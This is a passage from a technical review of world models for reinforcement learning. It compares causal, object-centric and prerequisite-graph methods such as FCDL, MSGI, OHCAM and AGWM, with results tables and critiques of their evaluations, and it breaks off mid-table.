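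4. The network for rule r computes a change from S_p, S_c and the rule's code, and the model adds this change to S_p.

The model repeats the selection and update steps to handle several interactions. In the test world, an object's shape determines its weight, and heavier objects can push lighter ones. A rule based on shape can therefore apply to a new combination of shape and colour.

Sehgal and colleagues ran two kinds of test. The first uses new sets of familiar objects, as in Object Library. In the second, which they call relational composition, objects with matching attributes move together, and the test uses new matching groups. In the "team" version, objects of the same colour move together. In the "sticky" version, they must also be adjacent.

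The COSMOS paper compares COSMOS with AlignedNPS, which is equivalent to COSMOS without symbols, and with its own reimplementation of HOWM. The table gives the squared error, in thousandths, for predicting the next image, with the error for reconstructing the current image in brackets.

| Test | COSMOS | AlignedNPS | HOWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sets, 3 objects | 0.77 (0.06) | 3.51 (2.69) | 9.89 (10.30) |
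| New sets, 5 objects | 0.41 (0.00) | 2.45 (1.22) | 12.00 (12.80) |
| Team, 3 objects | 4.60 (0.43) | 12.40 (8.36) | 8.92 (3.82) |
| Team, 5 objects | 5.53 (1.86) | 9.64 (3.12) | 7.01 (1.62) |
| Sticky, 3 objects | 4.23 (0.49) | 11.40 (7.72) | 7.94 (5.11) |
| Sticky, 5 objects | 4.15 (1.68) | 6.07 (2.47) | 6.21 (2.73) |

COSMOS has the lowest prediction error in every row, but prediction error includes error from drawing the image, which the numbers in brackets measure. On new sets of objects, HOWM's error is about the same whether it predicts the next image or redraws the current one, so its decoder alone could account for all of its prediction error. In the sticky test with three objects, subtracting the reconstruction error leaves about 3.7 for both COSMOS and AlignedNPS, and 2.8 for HOWM. These errors don't add up exactly, but the subtraction roughly suggests that the symbols mostly improved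 the images with three objects and also improved the predictions with five. Sehgal and colleagues observe that without the symbols, the ability to encode and decode images deteriorated during training.

They also found a problem with ranking scores like those used for C-SWM and HOWM. On new sets of three objects, HOWM had the best ranking score, 0.55 against 0.30 for COSMOS, even though its images were poor. They attribute this to partial collapse, in which the encoder gives similar codes to many different states. Such a model can rank well without preserving the information a planner needs. In a separate planning test, where a simple planner chose actions one at a time, COSMOS stayed closest to the intended states on all datasets.

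COSMOS gets much of its knowledge about objects from external sources. It uses Segment Anything to separate the shapes because slot-based encoders struggled to do so, and the resulting masks matched the true ones perfectly in this environment. Its list of attributes must also include whatever determines which rule applies. If an object's weight depended on its material and the list contained only colour, shape and position, COSMOS could not use its symbols to select the right rule.

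Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph World Models*, survey this field and sort models by what their graphs represent. "Connectors" represent which places an agent can reach from each location, "simulators" represent physical interactions, and "reasoners" represent logical or causal relations. C-SWM is one of their founding examples of a simulator, and a graph of prerequisites would count as a reasoner. Among later simulators, ROCA builds its graph from pretrained object representations and uses the world model inside the network that estimates future reward. FIOC-WM further divides objects into attributes and extracts those relevant to interactions. Dyn-O separates an object's static features from its changing ones to cope with cluttered scenes. They credit ROCA with learning from less data and Dyn-O with better generalisation, but also list the lack of dedicated benchmarks and metrics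 among the field's gaps.

### Links that switch on and off

C-SWM and HOWM compute an effect for every pair of objects, even if most pairs don't interact. Causal models are designed to leave out irrelevant inputs. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) describes one such model, CDL. It estimates how much information each variable adds to the prediction of another once the rest are known, and keeps a link only if that amount exceeds a threshold. CDL then uses the same graph of links in every situation.

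A single causal graph is too coarse to represent prerequisites. In the crafting world, mining affects stone only if the agent has a pickaxe. A graph that covers agents with and without a pickaxe must include the link from mining to stone, so it can't show that the link is inactive for those without one.

Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, let the graph depend on the situation. Their model, FCDL, starts from a list of state and action variables and makes a prediction in four steps:

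1. An encoder turns the current state and action into a vector h.
2. The model finds the closest vector to h in a learned codebook of 16 entries. All states and actions with the same closest entry form one group.
3. A decoder turns that entry into a table A of zeros and ones, which specifies the variables that may influence each next value in this group.
4. For each variable, the dynamics network predicts the next value from the permitted inputs only and masks out the rest.

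FCDL trains the encoder, codebook, decoder and dynamics network together. The loss consists of the prediction error, a penalty of 0.001 for each active link, and a term that keeps h close to its codebook entry. The penalty favours grouping situations in which few links are active. In the crafting world, a good solution would put states with and without a pickaxe in different groups, and only the group with the pickaxe would have the link from mining to stone. The grouping would then encode the prerequisite, although FCDL does not represent it as an explicit rule.

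Hwang and colleagues tested this in Chemical, an environment with ten nodes, each with one of five colours. When the agent changes a node's colour, the change spreads to other nodes. In the "fork" version, many links are normally active, but if the root node is red, only the root influences the others. At test time the root is always red, and two, four or six of the other nodes show corrupted colours. The model should ignore the corrupted nodes, because they have no influence when the root is red. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the clean nodes, where guessing would get about 20%.

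| Model | Familiar states | 2 corrupted | 4 corrupted | 6 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.3 | 31.1 | 30.4 | 32.4 |
| CDL | 89.2 | 35.6 | 35.8 | 42.2 |
| Correct overall graph (oracle) | 89.6 | 33.9 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| FCDL | 89.5 | 66.4 | 58.5 | 49.1 |

All four models do equally well on familiar states, so ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The oracle model received the correct overall graph and still failed, because that graph lists every link that is ever active but not when each one is active. A correct graph therefore helps only if it also includes the conditions under which its links apply.

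The agents used model-predictive control to reach target colours. FCDL's average reward fell from 19.3 in training to between 13.6 and 15.3 in the tests, while the oracle model's fell from 19.6 to between 7.8 and 9.7. In Magnetic, a robot arm has to reach a moving ball. A box attracts the ball only if both are magnetic. When one of them was not magnetic and the box was in an unfamiliar place, FCDL's reward fell from 8.5 to 4.8, and no other model scored above 1.3. But FCDL's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.0 across eight runs.

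Like the missing-flower test in the crafting world, these tests measure whether the model can ignore irrelevant information. The red root and the non-magnetic object had both occurred in training, along with their patterns of links. Hwang and colleagues prove that the best-scoring solution recovers the true groups and their links, given a large enough codebook and standard assumptions, including that the model observes all the relevant variables. The proof covers only situations that the data contain. If a link was never active in training, leaving it out does not increase prediction error and avoids the penalty.

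The model also receives colours, positions and velocities directly. An agent that works from images would first have to extract these variables and would inherit its encoder's errors.

### Causal parts that correspond to words

Wang and Huang (2025), in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*, use the words of a task description to decide how to divide a latent state. Their model, WM3C, extends DreamerV3. For a task such as "push puck", it keeps one block of latent variables for the verb and another for the object. Each block c_i follows its own transition rule,

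c_i,t ~ p(c_i,t | l_i, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

where l_i is the word for that block. The whole previous state can influence each block, but only the block's own word acts on it directly. During training, an extra term strengthens the statistical dependence between a block and its word and weakens its dependence on the other words. Learned masks limit which latent variables the model uses to predict rewards and images.

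Wang and Huang prove that data from enough different words can separate the blocks, under assumptions that include an invertible relation between latent states and observations. A block with n latent variables needs n + 1 suitably varied words. The proof shows that each block can be recovered as a whole, but it does not establish how the variables inside a block relate to real quantities.

They first checked this on synthetic data with three blocks of two variables each. Each block had three possible words, which gives 27 tasks, and they held out three for testing. On the training tasks, the learned blocks explained on average 93% of the variance in the matching true blocks and only about 10% in the others. On the held-out tasks, WM3C's imagined rollouts tracked the true latent state better than those of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, another world-model agent. This does test recombination, but the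 test is easy because any pair of words occurs in three of the 27 tasks, so the 24 training tasks almost certainly included every pair.

The robot experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with 18 tasks for training and nine for testing. Seven of the test tasks combine familiar words in new ways. For example, an agent trained to open a drawer and close a door had to open a door. WM3C generally had higher success rates than DreamerV3 on these seven tasks. Results were mixed on the two tasks with an unfamiliar word.

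But each agent received 250,000 further training steps on each test task, almost as many as the average of about 280,000 per task in the original training. WM3C updated mainly its dynamics and policy, while DreamerV3 updated everything. The comparison therefore shows that WM3C's learned parts are a good starting point for more training, but it gives little evidence of what the agent can do on its first attempt. Wang and Huang expect some relearning to be necessary, because "open" requires different movements for a door and a window. Even when the verb and the object are both familiar, the model has to learn part of how they interact from the new task.

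### Looking for the situations that matter

FCDL learns from whatever data the agent collects, whereas the agent in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for missing evidence. The paper's example is a door that opens when pushed unless it is locked. An agent that averages over both cases learns an unreliable link from pushing to opening. The paper instead represents the world with a meta-causal graph, which consists of several causal graphs and a function that assigns each state to one of them. States in which the door is locked are assigned to a graph without that link.

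The model finds these graphs with an encoder, a codebook and a decoder, much as FCDL does. What it adds is a reward for exploration. For each possible link, the decoder outputs a probability that the link exists, and the agent earns more reward in states where these probabilities are uncertain:

R = Σ_{i,j} H(M̂_{C(X)}[i,j]).

Here M̂ is the table of link probabilities for the current state X, and H is the entropy, which is highest at a probability of one half and zero at a probability of zero or one. The agent then intervenes by setting a variable X_i to a new value, and the model compares the probability of X_j's next value with and without the intervention. Training raises the probability of a link from i to j if the intervention makes that value more probable, and lowers it if the intervention makes that value less probable. Zhao and colleagues prove that interventions can identify a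 graph if, for every link, at least one intervention changes exactly one of the two linked variables.

They used the same Chemical tests as Hwang and colleagues, including a "chain" version in which only a chain of links stays active when the root is red. The table shows accuracy in percent and includes both published sets of FCDL results.

| Test | Meta-causal graph | FCDL, from Zhao and colleagues | FCDL, from Hwang and colleagues |
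|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, 2 corrupted | 63.2 | 57.8 | 66.4 |
| Fork, 4 corrupted | 50.5 | 49.3 | 58.5 |
| Fork, 6 corrupted | 50.0 | 47.7 | 49.1 |
| Chain, 2 corrupted | 52.0 | 50.7 | 60.3 |
| Chain, 4 corrupted | 49.8 | 48.8 | 56.6 |
| Chain, 6 corrupted | 49.7 | 48.1 | 53.3 |

The new method beats FCDL in every row of its own comparison, but it beats the figures Hwang and colleagues originally reported in only one row. The standard deviations range from about 4 to 14 points, so even the favourable comparison is weak evidence of an improvement. Checking links by intervention seemed to help in the fork tests, where accuracy with two corrupted nodes fell from 63.2% to 48.3% without it. The check made almost no difference in the chain tests.

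Interventions are also harder in most worlds than in Chemical. An agent in the crafting world can't directly set its pickaxe entry to yes, because it first has to make the tool. It can easily test the opposite case by trying to mine with empty hands, which the expert's record doesn't include. But the exploration reward depends on the model's uncertainty, so if the model is already certain that mining always gives stone, the entropy of that link is zero and the agent gets no reward for checking.

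The same problem arises in situations the agent has never encountered. Both FCDL and the meta-causal model assign every state to the nearest codebook entry, even if no entry fits. If an agent has pushed only unlocked doors, its model will probably assign the first locked door to the entry for unlocked ones and predict that it will open.

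## Inferring a prerequisite graph from experience

An agent can also learn a prerequisite as an explicit logical formula, such as "stone requires a pickaxe", instead of storing it in a network's weights. Research on subtask graphs took this approach in 2018, before most of the world models described above existed. A subtask graph is a prerequisite graph whose nodes are subtasks, such as "get wood" or "light the furnace". Each subtask has a reward and a prerequisite written with AND, OR and NOT. For example, lighting a furnace may require firewood OR coal. A NOT means that completing one subtask blocks another.

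### Planning with a given graph

Sohn, Oh and Lee (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies*, gave an agent the whole graph and had it collect as much reward as possible within a time limit. At each step the agent receives an image, a binary completion vector x that marks the subtasks it has completed, and a binary eligibility vector e that marks those available now. At the level of subtasks, e represents the set of applicable actions F(s). The agent also has a trained skill for each subtask, so it only has to decide which subtask to do next.

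That decision is hard because a subtask may earn nothing itself but unlock others that do. A rule called graph reward propagation, or GRProp, deals with this by passing reward back along the edges:

1. With r as the list of rewards, the total earned so far is r·x.
2. GRProp credits half of each reward for making a subtask available and half for completing it, which gives U = r·(x + e)/2.
3. The vector e depends on x through AND and OR, which jump between 0 and 1. GRProp replaces them with smooth functions, so meeting one of two requirements counts as partial progress.
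4. It then computes how much U would rise if each subtask were slightly more complete, and favours the subtasks with the highest values.

If stone were the only source of reward in the crafting world, crafting the pickaxe would still get a positive value because it makes stone available. A subtask that blocks a valuable one gets a negative contribution, so the agent can avoid it even if it gives an immediate reward.

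GRProp ignores distances on the map. Sohn and colleagues therefore trained a network, the neural subtask graph solver (NSGS), that processes the graph in both directions and estimates from the image how long each subtask will take. It first learns to imitate GRProp and then improves through reinforcement learning.

They tested it in a grid world called Playground, where a generator draws random prerequisites for each graph. The agent trained on 500 graphs, each with 13 subtasks in four layers, and was tested on 2,000 new graphs. In the table, 0 is the score for choosing available subtasks at random and 1 is the score of the best sequence found by exhaustive search. The greedy agent always takes the available subtask with the largest reward. The last column is for an agent that received x and e but no graph, and practised on each test graph separately.

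| Layers | Subtasks | NSGS | GRProp | Greedy | No graph, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 0.820 | 0.721 | 0.164 | 0.346 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.785 | 0.682 | 0.144 | 0.296 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.715 | 0.623 | 0.178 | 0.193 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.527 | 0.424 | 0.228 | 0.188 |

Playground tests held-out rule combinations. The agent without a graph always knew which subtasks were available and still did poorly. It had little practice on each graph, but the result suggests that an agent also needs to know what each subtask unlocks.

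NSGS did worse on the deeper graphs even though every graph it received was correct, so the decline must come from choosing subtasks in a poor order. Search helps find a better order. On the four-layer graphs with 15 subtasks, a tree search guided by NSGS reached about 0.97 after 33,000 simulations, while unguided search needed about 32,000 to match NSGS without search.

Without the imitation stage, NSGS scored only 0.046 on the smallest graphs. It received the graph as input but did not learn how to use it from reward alone.

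The second domain, Mining, is a weaker test of recombination. Its 640 graphs all come from one handwritten set of Minecraft-like recipes and differ in which of the more advanced items they leave out. Each item has the same requirements wherever it appears, so an agent could memorise them. NSGS earned an average reward of 8.19 on the 440 test graphs, compared with 2.79 for random choices.

### From a record to a formula

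In the next version of the problem, the agent has to work out the graph itself. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (Sohn, Woo and colleagues, 2020) introduced MSGI, an agent that explores a new task for a few episodes, infers its graph, and then uses GRProp to act on it. MSGI's version of GRProp counts a requirement as partly met once it is available, so reward can flow back through several layers of the graph.

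MSGI records x and e at every step. For each subtask, it looks for a formula that takes x as input and gives the recorded availability at every step. Suppose that it wants to know what subtask C requires, and that the record contains these four situations:

| A completed | B completed | C available |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

C is available with both A and B but not with either alone, so it requires both. No other rule about A and B fits all four rows.

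MSGI finds this rule with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the rows by the entry that best separates "available" from "not available". Splitting by A puts the two rows without A in one group, where C is never available. C is available in only one of the two rows with A, so the tree splits them by B. Only the branch "A yes, B yes" ends in "available", and MSGI writes it as "A AND B". If several branches end in "available", MSGI joins them with OR.

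Now suppose that the agent always completed A and B together before checking C. The record contains only the first and last rows, and four formulas fit it: "A", "B", "A AND B" and "A OR B". A decision tree would choose "A" or "B" arbitrarily, because a single split already separates the two rows perfectly. More data of the same kind would not help. The agent has to complete one subtask without the other:

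| True prerequisite of C | C available after A alone? | C available after B alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes |
| A AND B | No | No |
| A OR B | Yes | Yes |

Each formula gives a different pair of results, so the two trials together identify the formula. One trial is not enough, because if C is unavailable after A alone, C could require only B or both A and B.

Sometimes the rules make one of these trials impossible. In the crafting world, the pickaxe requires wood and a table, but the agent can't have a table without first having wood. A decision tree would include only the table as a requirement for the pickaxe. This omission causes no errors in that world, but it would in one where the agent starts with a table and no wood.

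The eligibility vector makes the graph much easier to infer than it would be from actions and their results alone. The crafting expert's record fits the false rule that mining always works. If the record also listed whether mining was available in each state, it would contradict this rule without any failed attempts, because mining was unavailable in all three states before the expert had a pickaxe.

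### Exploring to find the graph

MSGI still has to reach informative combinations. During exploration it earns a bonus whenever x is a combination it has not seen before in that task. The size of the bonus is

w = Σ_i log(n_i(0) + n_i(1)) / n_i(e_i),

where n_i(1) and n_i(0) count how often subtask i has been available and unavailable so far, and e_i is its current status. The bonus is therefore larger when a subtask has a status that it has rarely had. After seeing A and B only together, the agent would earn a bonus for completing either one alone. The bonus depends on counts, so unlike the exploration reward in the meta-causal model, it doesn't vanish when the agent is confident in a false rule.

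On the 440 Mining test graphs, an agent trained to explore in this way made 90% of subtasks available or complete at least once, compared with 85% for a random explorer. On the six-layer Playground graphs, the figures were 75% and 58%. The subtasks an agent misses tend to be the deepest. In one Mining task, the random explorer never met all the requirements for smelting gold or crafting a necklace in 50 episodes, so it failed to infer their prerequisites.

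RL² is an agent that adapts through a recurrent memory and does not build an explicit graph. MSGI did better than RL² on all the unseen Playground and Mining tasks. MSGI kept improving when given more exploration time than in training, while RL² levelled off or got worse on several sets of larger graphs.

The most direct measurement of the inferred rules comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. After 20 episodes, MSGI had inferred formulas for 163 prerequisites. Over all possible combinations of completed subtasks, at least 94% of its "available" predictions were correct, and it identified at least 96% of the cases in which a subtask was available. This is a demanding check because it includes combinations the agent never reached. However, the game's technology tree is the same in every task, so the experiment shows that MSGI can learn one large graph quickly but does not test whether it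 can handle a rearranged one.

In a simulated kitchen with 148 subtasks, agents earned a reward only for serving food or drink, which takes about six subtasks. After 20 episodes, MSGI averaged a reward of about 2.4 per episode, or roughly two dishes served. An agent that learned from reward without inferring a graph almost never served anything, because it rarely met all the requirements by chance.

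### Reusing a graph in another task

MSGI starts every task with an empty graph. Sohn, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Inference and Transfer of Compositional Task Structures for Few-shot Task Generalization*, added a memory of earlier tasks. Their agent, MTSGI, looks for a stored task that shares many subtasks with the new one and on which it performed well. It then combines the action preferences that GRProp derives from the stored graph with those from the graph it is building:

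π(action) ∝ GRProp(new graph)^α × GRProp(stored graph)^(1−α).

The main test used symbolic versions of the checkout process on 15 shopping and travel websites. The agent had to fill in the required fields, move through the pages and place the order, while avoiding links that ended the episode. It trained on one randomly chosen site and was tested on another. On the five sites that Sohn and colleagues feature, it completed more than 75% of orders before exploring the new site and was nearly optimal after 1,000 steps. Its inferred graph for Walmart lacked only two edges.

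Checkout pages have much in common, so these results mostly show that an agent can reuse a similar graph. Sohn and colleagues argue that multiplying the two sets of preferences acts roughly like taking the union of their prerequisites. That works well if the new site has an extra requirement, but if it has dropped one, the stored graph may still lead the agent to complete an unnecessary step.

### Rules with variables

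An agent whose graph has separate nodes for "pick up apple" and "pick up pear" can't use it to work out what picking up a cabbage requires. Liu, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Parameterized Task Structure for Generalization to Unseen Entities*, replaced the object names with variables. Their method, PSGI, learns one rule for "pick up X" from the records of all the objects the agent has tried. The rule covers both what the action requires and what it changes.

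Objects do not all follow the same rule. A cabbage needs slicing before the agent cooks it, for example, but an egg doesn't. PSGI therefore also needs attributes, which it infers as follows:

1. It represents each object by a word embedding, a list of 50 numbers that places words with similar uses close together.
2. It groups the known objects in every possible way and treats membership of each group as a candidate attribute.
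3. Decision trees select the attributes that help predict when an action is available.
4. A new object takes the attributes of the known object with the nearest embedding.

The table shows PSGI's accuracy in labelling the attributes of 20 new objects and its success rates on new tasks. MSGI cannot transfer a graph to these tasks.

| Environment | Attributes correct (%) | Success with no exploration (%) | Success after 1,000 steps (%) |
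|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 94.9 | Over 50 | Over 90 |
| Mining | 87.9 | Over 20 | Over 80 |
| AI2Thor (a more complex kitchen) | 82.3 | Over 5 | Over 30 |

Small labelling errors can spoil a long plan. If a plan depended on five attributes, each labelled with 82.3% accuracy, and the errors were independent, all five would be correct only 38% of the time. The success rates don't measure performance on new objects alone, because each task draws its objects at random from a pool that includes familiar ones.

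Sharing rules made learning much more efficient. After 2,000 steps in Cooking, PSGI had inferred every prerequisite correctly, while an extended version of MSGI without variables had an error rate of 38%. For this comparison, Liu and colleagues supplied the true attributes, and PSGI had to infer which ones mattered. When PSGI infers the attributes itself, it relies on knowledge from the text used to train the embeddings. In an ordinary kitchen, an unfamiliar vegetable probably behaves like the one whose name has the most similar embedding, but not in altered worlds like those in Mars.

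### Choosing the most informative trial

Researchers in automated planning have studied a closely related problem, called action-model learning, for decades. A symbolic action model lists each action's prerequisites and effects in terms of predicates, which are statements such as "the can is on the plate". The classic format, STRIPS, gives an action the same effects whenever it works. This is too simple for wiping a plate, because a clean sponge cleans the plate and a dirty one makes it worse. These effects are conditional, meaning that each has its own prerequisite. Wiping may also knock off whatever is on the plate, which is a quantified effect because it applies to every object that meets a condition.

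Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, present OHCAM, which learns such models while it acts. For each action and each possible change, OHCAM starts with the simplest hypotheses: the action never causes the change, or always does. It then adds conditions one at a time. The score of a hypothesis h is

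L(h) = |C| log α + (number of wrong predictions) log ε,

where |C| is the number of conditions, and α and ε are between 0 and 1. Both terms are penalties, so an extra condition is worthwhile only if it removes enough errors. A wrong prediction lowers a hypothesis's score without eliminating it, which matters when a camera sometimes misreads the scene.

Adding a condition makes a rule apply less often. This can remove wrong predictions of change, but it can't recover changes the rule already misses. OHCAM can therefore calculate the best score that any extension of a hypothesis could reach, and it skips extensions that can't beat the current best. Jewett and colleagues prove that this search still finds a highest-scoring hypothesis.

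To choose its next action, OHCAM keeps up to 128 leading hypotheses for each rule and measures how much their predicted outcomes differ. It simulates sequences of four actions, picks the one with the largest expected difference, executes its first action and updates the scores.

OHCAM joins conditions only with AND, so in the example where A and B always occur together, the hypotheses "A", "B" and "A AND B" remain. With α = 0.1, their weights are in the ratio 10 : 10 : 1. The agent would learn nothing from attempting C after both A and B, because all three hypotheses predict success. The outcome of attempting C after A alone has an uncertainty of almost 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no outcome. If that attempt fails, "B" and "A AND B" remain, and the outcome of attempting C after B alone still has an uncertainty of 0.44 bits. OHCAM's measure therefore favours the same two trials that settled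 the question above, whereas MSGI's bonus rewards any new combination, even one on which all the plausible formulas agree.

Jewett and colleagues gave OHCAM 100 actions in each of six planning domains, then tested whether a standard planner could solve ten harder problems with the learned model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Conditional-SAM and Cluster&Intersect learned from 100 actions in expert demonstrations. OLAM chose its own actions but can learn only STRIPS models.

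| Domain | OHCAM | Conditional-SAM | Cluster&Intersect | OLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96 | 100 | 98 | 20 |
| Maintenance | 100 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Briefcase | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Miconic | 100 | 82 | 100 | 0 |
| CityCar | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nurikabe | 96 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

OHCAM's advantage comes partly from the quality of its data. The other methods generally solved more problems when they learned from actions OHCAM had chosen rather than from random ones. CityCar was the hardest domain because one effect occurs only if the agent destroys a road while a car is on it, which rarely happens during exploration.

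Accurate predictions were neither necessary nor sufficient for task success here. In Nurikabe, Conditional-SAM scored 100% for precision and recall on both applicable actions and effects, yet it solved none of the problems. Jewett and colleagues report that its learned prerequisites were often so complex that the planner ran out of time. In Miconic, an elevator domain, Cluster&Intersect underestimated how many passengers would board but still solved every problem, because visiting a floor twice carried no penalty.

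OHCAM also worked on a real robot arm with about 5% noise. After 250 actions, it solved all ten tasks with magnetic blocks that stick together and all five plate-cleaning tasks. A model without conditional effects solved 20% of the block tasks and 40% of the plate-cleaning tasks. The test problems had new arrangements or more objects but followed the rules OHCAM had learned, so these experiments do not show how quickly it would recover if a rule changed.

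### What the agents are given

All these methods start with information that an agent working from images would have to extract for itself.

| Method | Given | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| NSGS | Graph and rewards, status and availability of each subtask, trained skills | How to choose an order |
| MSGI | Status and availability of each subtask, trained skills | Prerequisites and rewards |
| MTSGI | The same, with matching names across tasks | The same, starting from an earlier graph |
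| PSGI | Status of each subtask, availability of each skill, trained skills, objects and their embeddings | Prerequisites, effects, attributes and rewards |
| OHCAM | Predicates, actions and the objects they involve, states before and after each action, whether the action worked | Prerequisites and effects |

The first four methods always know F(s) for the current state. What they have to infer, or read from the graph, is how F will change as they complete more subtasks. Their results are therefore not comparable with those of a world model that must predict from pixels whether an action will work. OHCAM has less help in this respect, because it finds out whether an action is possible only by trying it. (AGWM, the subject of the next section, connects a prerequisite graph to a learned world model, and other systems have language models propose the rules.)

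The choice of status entries also limits what an agent can learn. Mineral stocks in StarCraft II change continuously, so Sohn and colleagues turned them into subtasks such as "have at least 50" and "have at least 75". If they had left out the threshold for a building, the agent could not have expressed that building's exact mineral requirement as a formula over the remaining entries.

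## AGWM: a world model conditioned on a prerequisite graph

The subtask-graph agents use their graph to decide what to do next, but they don't predict what the world will look like afterwards. AGWM (Affordance-Grounded World Model), which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a prerequisite graph to a Dreamer-type world model. The graph is meant to keep imagined rollouts consistent with what the agent has unlocked, so that the model doesn't imagine an empty-handed agent mining stone. Zhang and colleagues claim that AGWM makes smaller errors over several steps and handles rule combinations that were absent from training. Their evidence is mixed for the first claim and weak for the second.

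### The graph as a list of bits

AGWM starts from a recurrent latent model like Dreamer's. GRU is its recurrent network, f_dyn predicts the next code, and Dec turns that code into an observation:

h_t = GRU([z_t, a_t], h_{t−1})

ẑ_{t+1} = f_dyn(h_t)

ô_{t+1} = Dec(ẑ_{t+1})

AGWM adds to this a vector g_t of zeros and ones. If the prerequisite graph has N items and E arrows, N bits record which items the agent has achieved, N bits record which are reachable, and E bits record which arrows are satisfied. The crafting world has four items and four arrows, so its vector has 12 bits. The table shows these bits before and after an agent, which already has wood and a table, crafts a pickaxe.

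| Bits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved: wood, table, pickaxe, stone | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Reachable: wood, table, pickaxe, stone | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Satisfied: wood→table, wood→pickaxe, table→pickaxe, pickaxe→stone | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

An item is "reachable" here if the agent has met its prerequisites, whether or not the agent already has the item. Zhang and colleagues also give a second definition that excludes items the agent already has. Under that definition, the pickaxe's reachable bit would fall from 1 to 0 when the agent makes the pickaxe, which conflicts with AGWM's rule that bits never return to 0.

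The arrows are fixed. The researchers drew them by hand for each environment, so AGWM doesn't have to discover its structure from data as FCDL does. Given the arrows, the achieved bits determine all the others, so 15 of the 60 bits in the Craftax vector carry all the information.

The formal test for a structure-changing event compares the applicable actions before and after:

SC(s_t, a_t) = 1 if F(s_{t+1}) ≠ F(s_t), and 0 otherwise.

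The training labels instead mark an event whenever g changes. In the crafting world, mining the first stone changes g but unlocks nothing. In Hafner's Crafter, making a pickaxe requires a nearby table, so walking up to the table or away from it changes whether the agent can make one, but g stays the same. AGWM therefore learns to detect progress through the technology tree, which only partly overlaps with changes in F(s).

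### One pickaxe, step by step

Suppose the model is generating a rollout in which the agent has wood and a table, and the next action is to craft the pickaxe.

1. A linear layer turns the 12 bits of g_t into a vector e_t of 64 numbers.
2. The memory update receives this vector as an extra input: h_t = GRU([z_t, a_t, e_t], h_{t−1}).
3. An event classifier estimates the probability that the action changes the graph, p̂ = σ(f_sc(h_t, a_t, e_t)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For this action it should be close to 1.
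4. A graph predictor estimates the probability that each bit will be 1 at the next step: ĝ_{t+1} = σ(f_graph(h_t, a_t, e_t)). The model rounds these to zeros and ones. If the prediction is right, three bits switch on.
5. The model combines the rounded bits with the current ones by OR, so any bit that was 1 stays 1. The agent can't lose its table in imagination.
6. The decoder produces the next observation from both ẑ_{t+1} and the new vector e_{t+1}. Since e_{t+1} contains the pickaxe, the decoder can draw its icon in the inventory.

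If the next imagined action is to mine, the input already includes the pickaxe bit, so the network can learn that mining yields stone when this bit is on and nothing when it is off.

It doesn't have to learn this, however. Zhang and colleagues describe the graph as a gate that enforces "action legality", but in their equations it is just another input to the recurrent network and the decoder. No term cancels the effect of an action whose prerequisites are missing. They also trained AGWM on expert trajectories, in which an agent seldom tries to mine with empty hands, so the network sees few examples of the second half of the rule.

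A separate rule, the frontier constraint, encodes prerequisites by letting an item's bit switch on only if the items it requires are already there. That would stop an imagined agent from getting stone without a pickaxe. The OR rule keeps a bit on once it has been switched on, which prevents items from being lost but also makes mistakes permanent. If the predictor wrongly switches on the pickaxe's bit at step two, the imagined agent keeps the pickaxe for the rest of the rollout and may use it to mine stone.

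Training minimises the sum of four errors:

L = L_recon + L_dyn + 1.0 × L_SC + 2.0 × L_graph

The first two are squared errors in the predicted observation and the predicted code. L_SC is the classifier's error, and L_graph is the predictor's error averaged over all the bits. Both are cross-entropies, which penalise confident mistakes heavily. Only 5% to 15% of steps contain an event, so a classifier could do well by never predicting one. Zhang and colleagues therefore count errors on real events five times. With this weighting, a well-trained classifier should report an event whenever its true probability exceeds one in six.

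AGWM gives the graph to the decoder as well, to keep the model from ignoring it. If only the recurrent network received e_t, it could learn to give this input no weight. When the decoder also uses the graph, a wrong bit can make the reconstructed image less accurate, so the reconstruction error also trains the graph predictor.

During training, AGWM receives the correct bits from the environment's internal state. At test time it relies on its own predictions, but it has already learned from information that the plain model never received. This makes it hard to attribute any advantage over the plain model to the graph.

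### Where the prediction error fell

The experiments compare AGWM with a plain recurrent model and with SC-Only, which adds the event classifier but no graph. The researchers trained each model on 500 expert trajectories per environment, using three random seeds. In the main test, a model receives ten real observations, then predicts the next eight steps without further observations, and the researchers measure the squared error at each step.

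Five of the eight environments are small gridworlds that Zhang and colleagues made for their experiments. In KeyDungeon, the agent needs a key to open a door and reach a chest. In Forage, it collects six coloured squares in any order, and Harvest is the same with eight. Relay has a chain of four items. Collecting one dulls its colour and unlocks the next, which lights up. Cascade extends the chain to five.

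The other three are MiniHack's LavaCross task, Crafter, and an environment the researchers call Craftax. This environment's 17 actions and observations of 1,345 numbers match Craftax-Classic rather than the full Craftax game.

The table gives errors in thousandths, with the depth that Zhang and colleagues assign to each environment.

| Environment | Depth | Plain, average | AGWM, average | Plain, step 1 → step 8 | AGWM, step 1 → step 8 |
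|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyDungeon | 1 | 10.64 | 5.63 | 8.53 → 12.39 | 2.35 → 9.05 |
| Forage | 1 | 11.58 | 6.95 | 20.11 → 4.33 | 12.47 → 2.27 |
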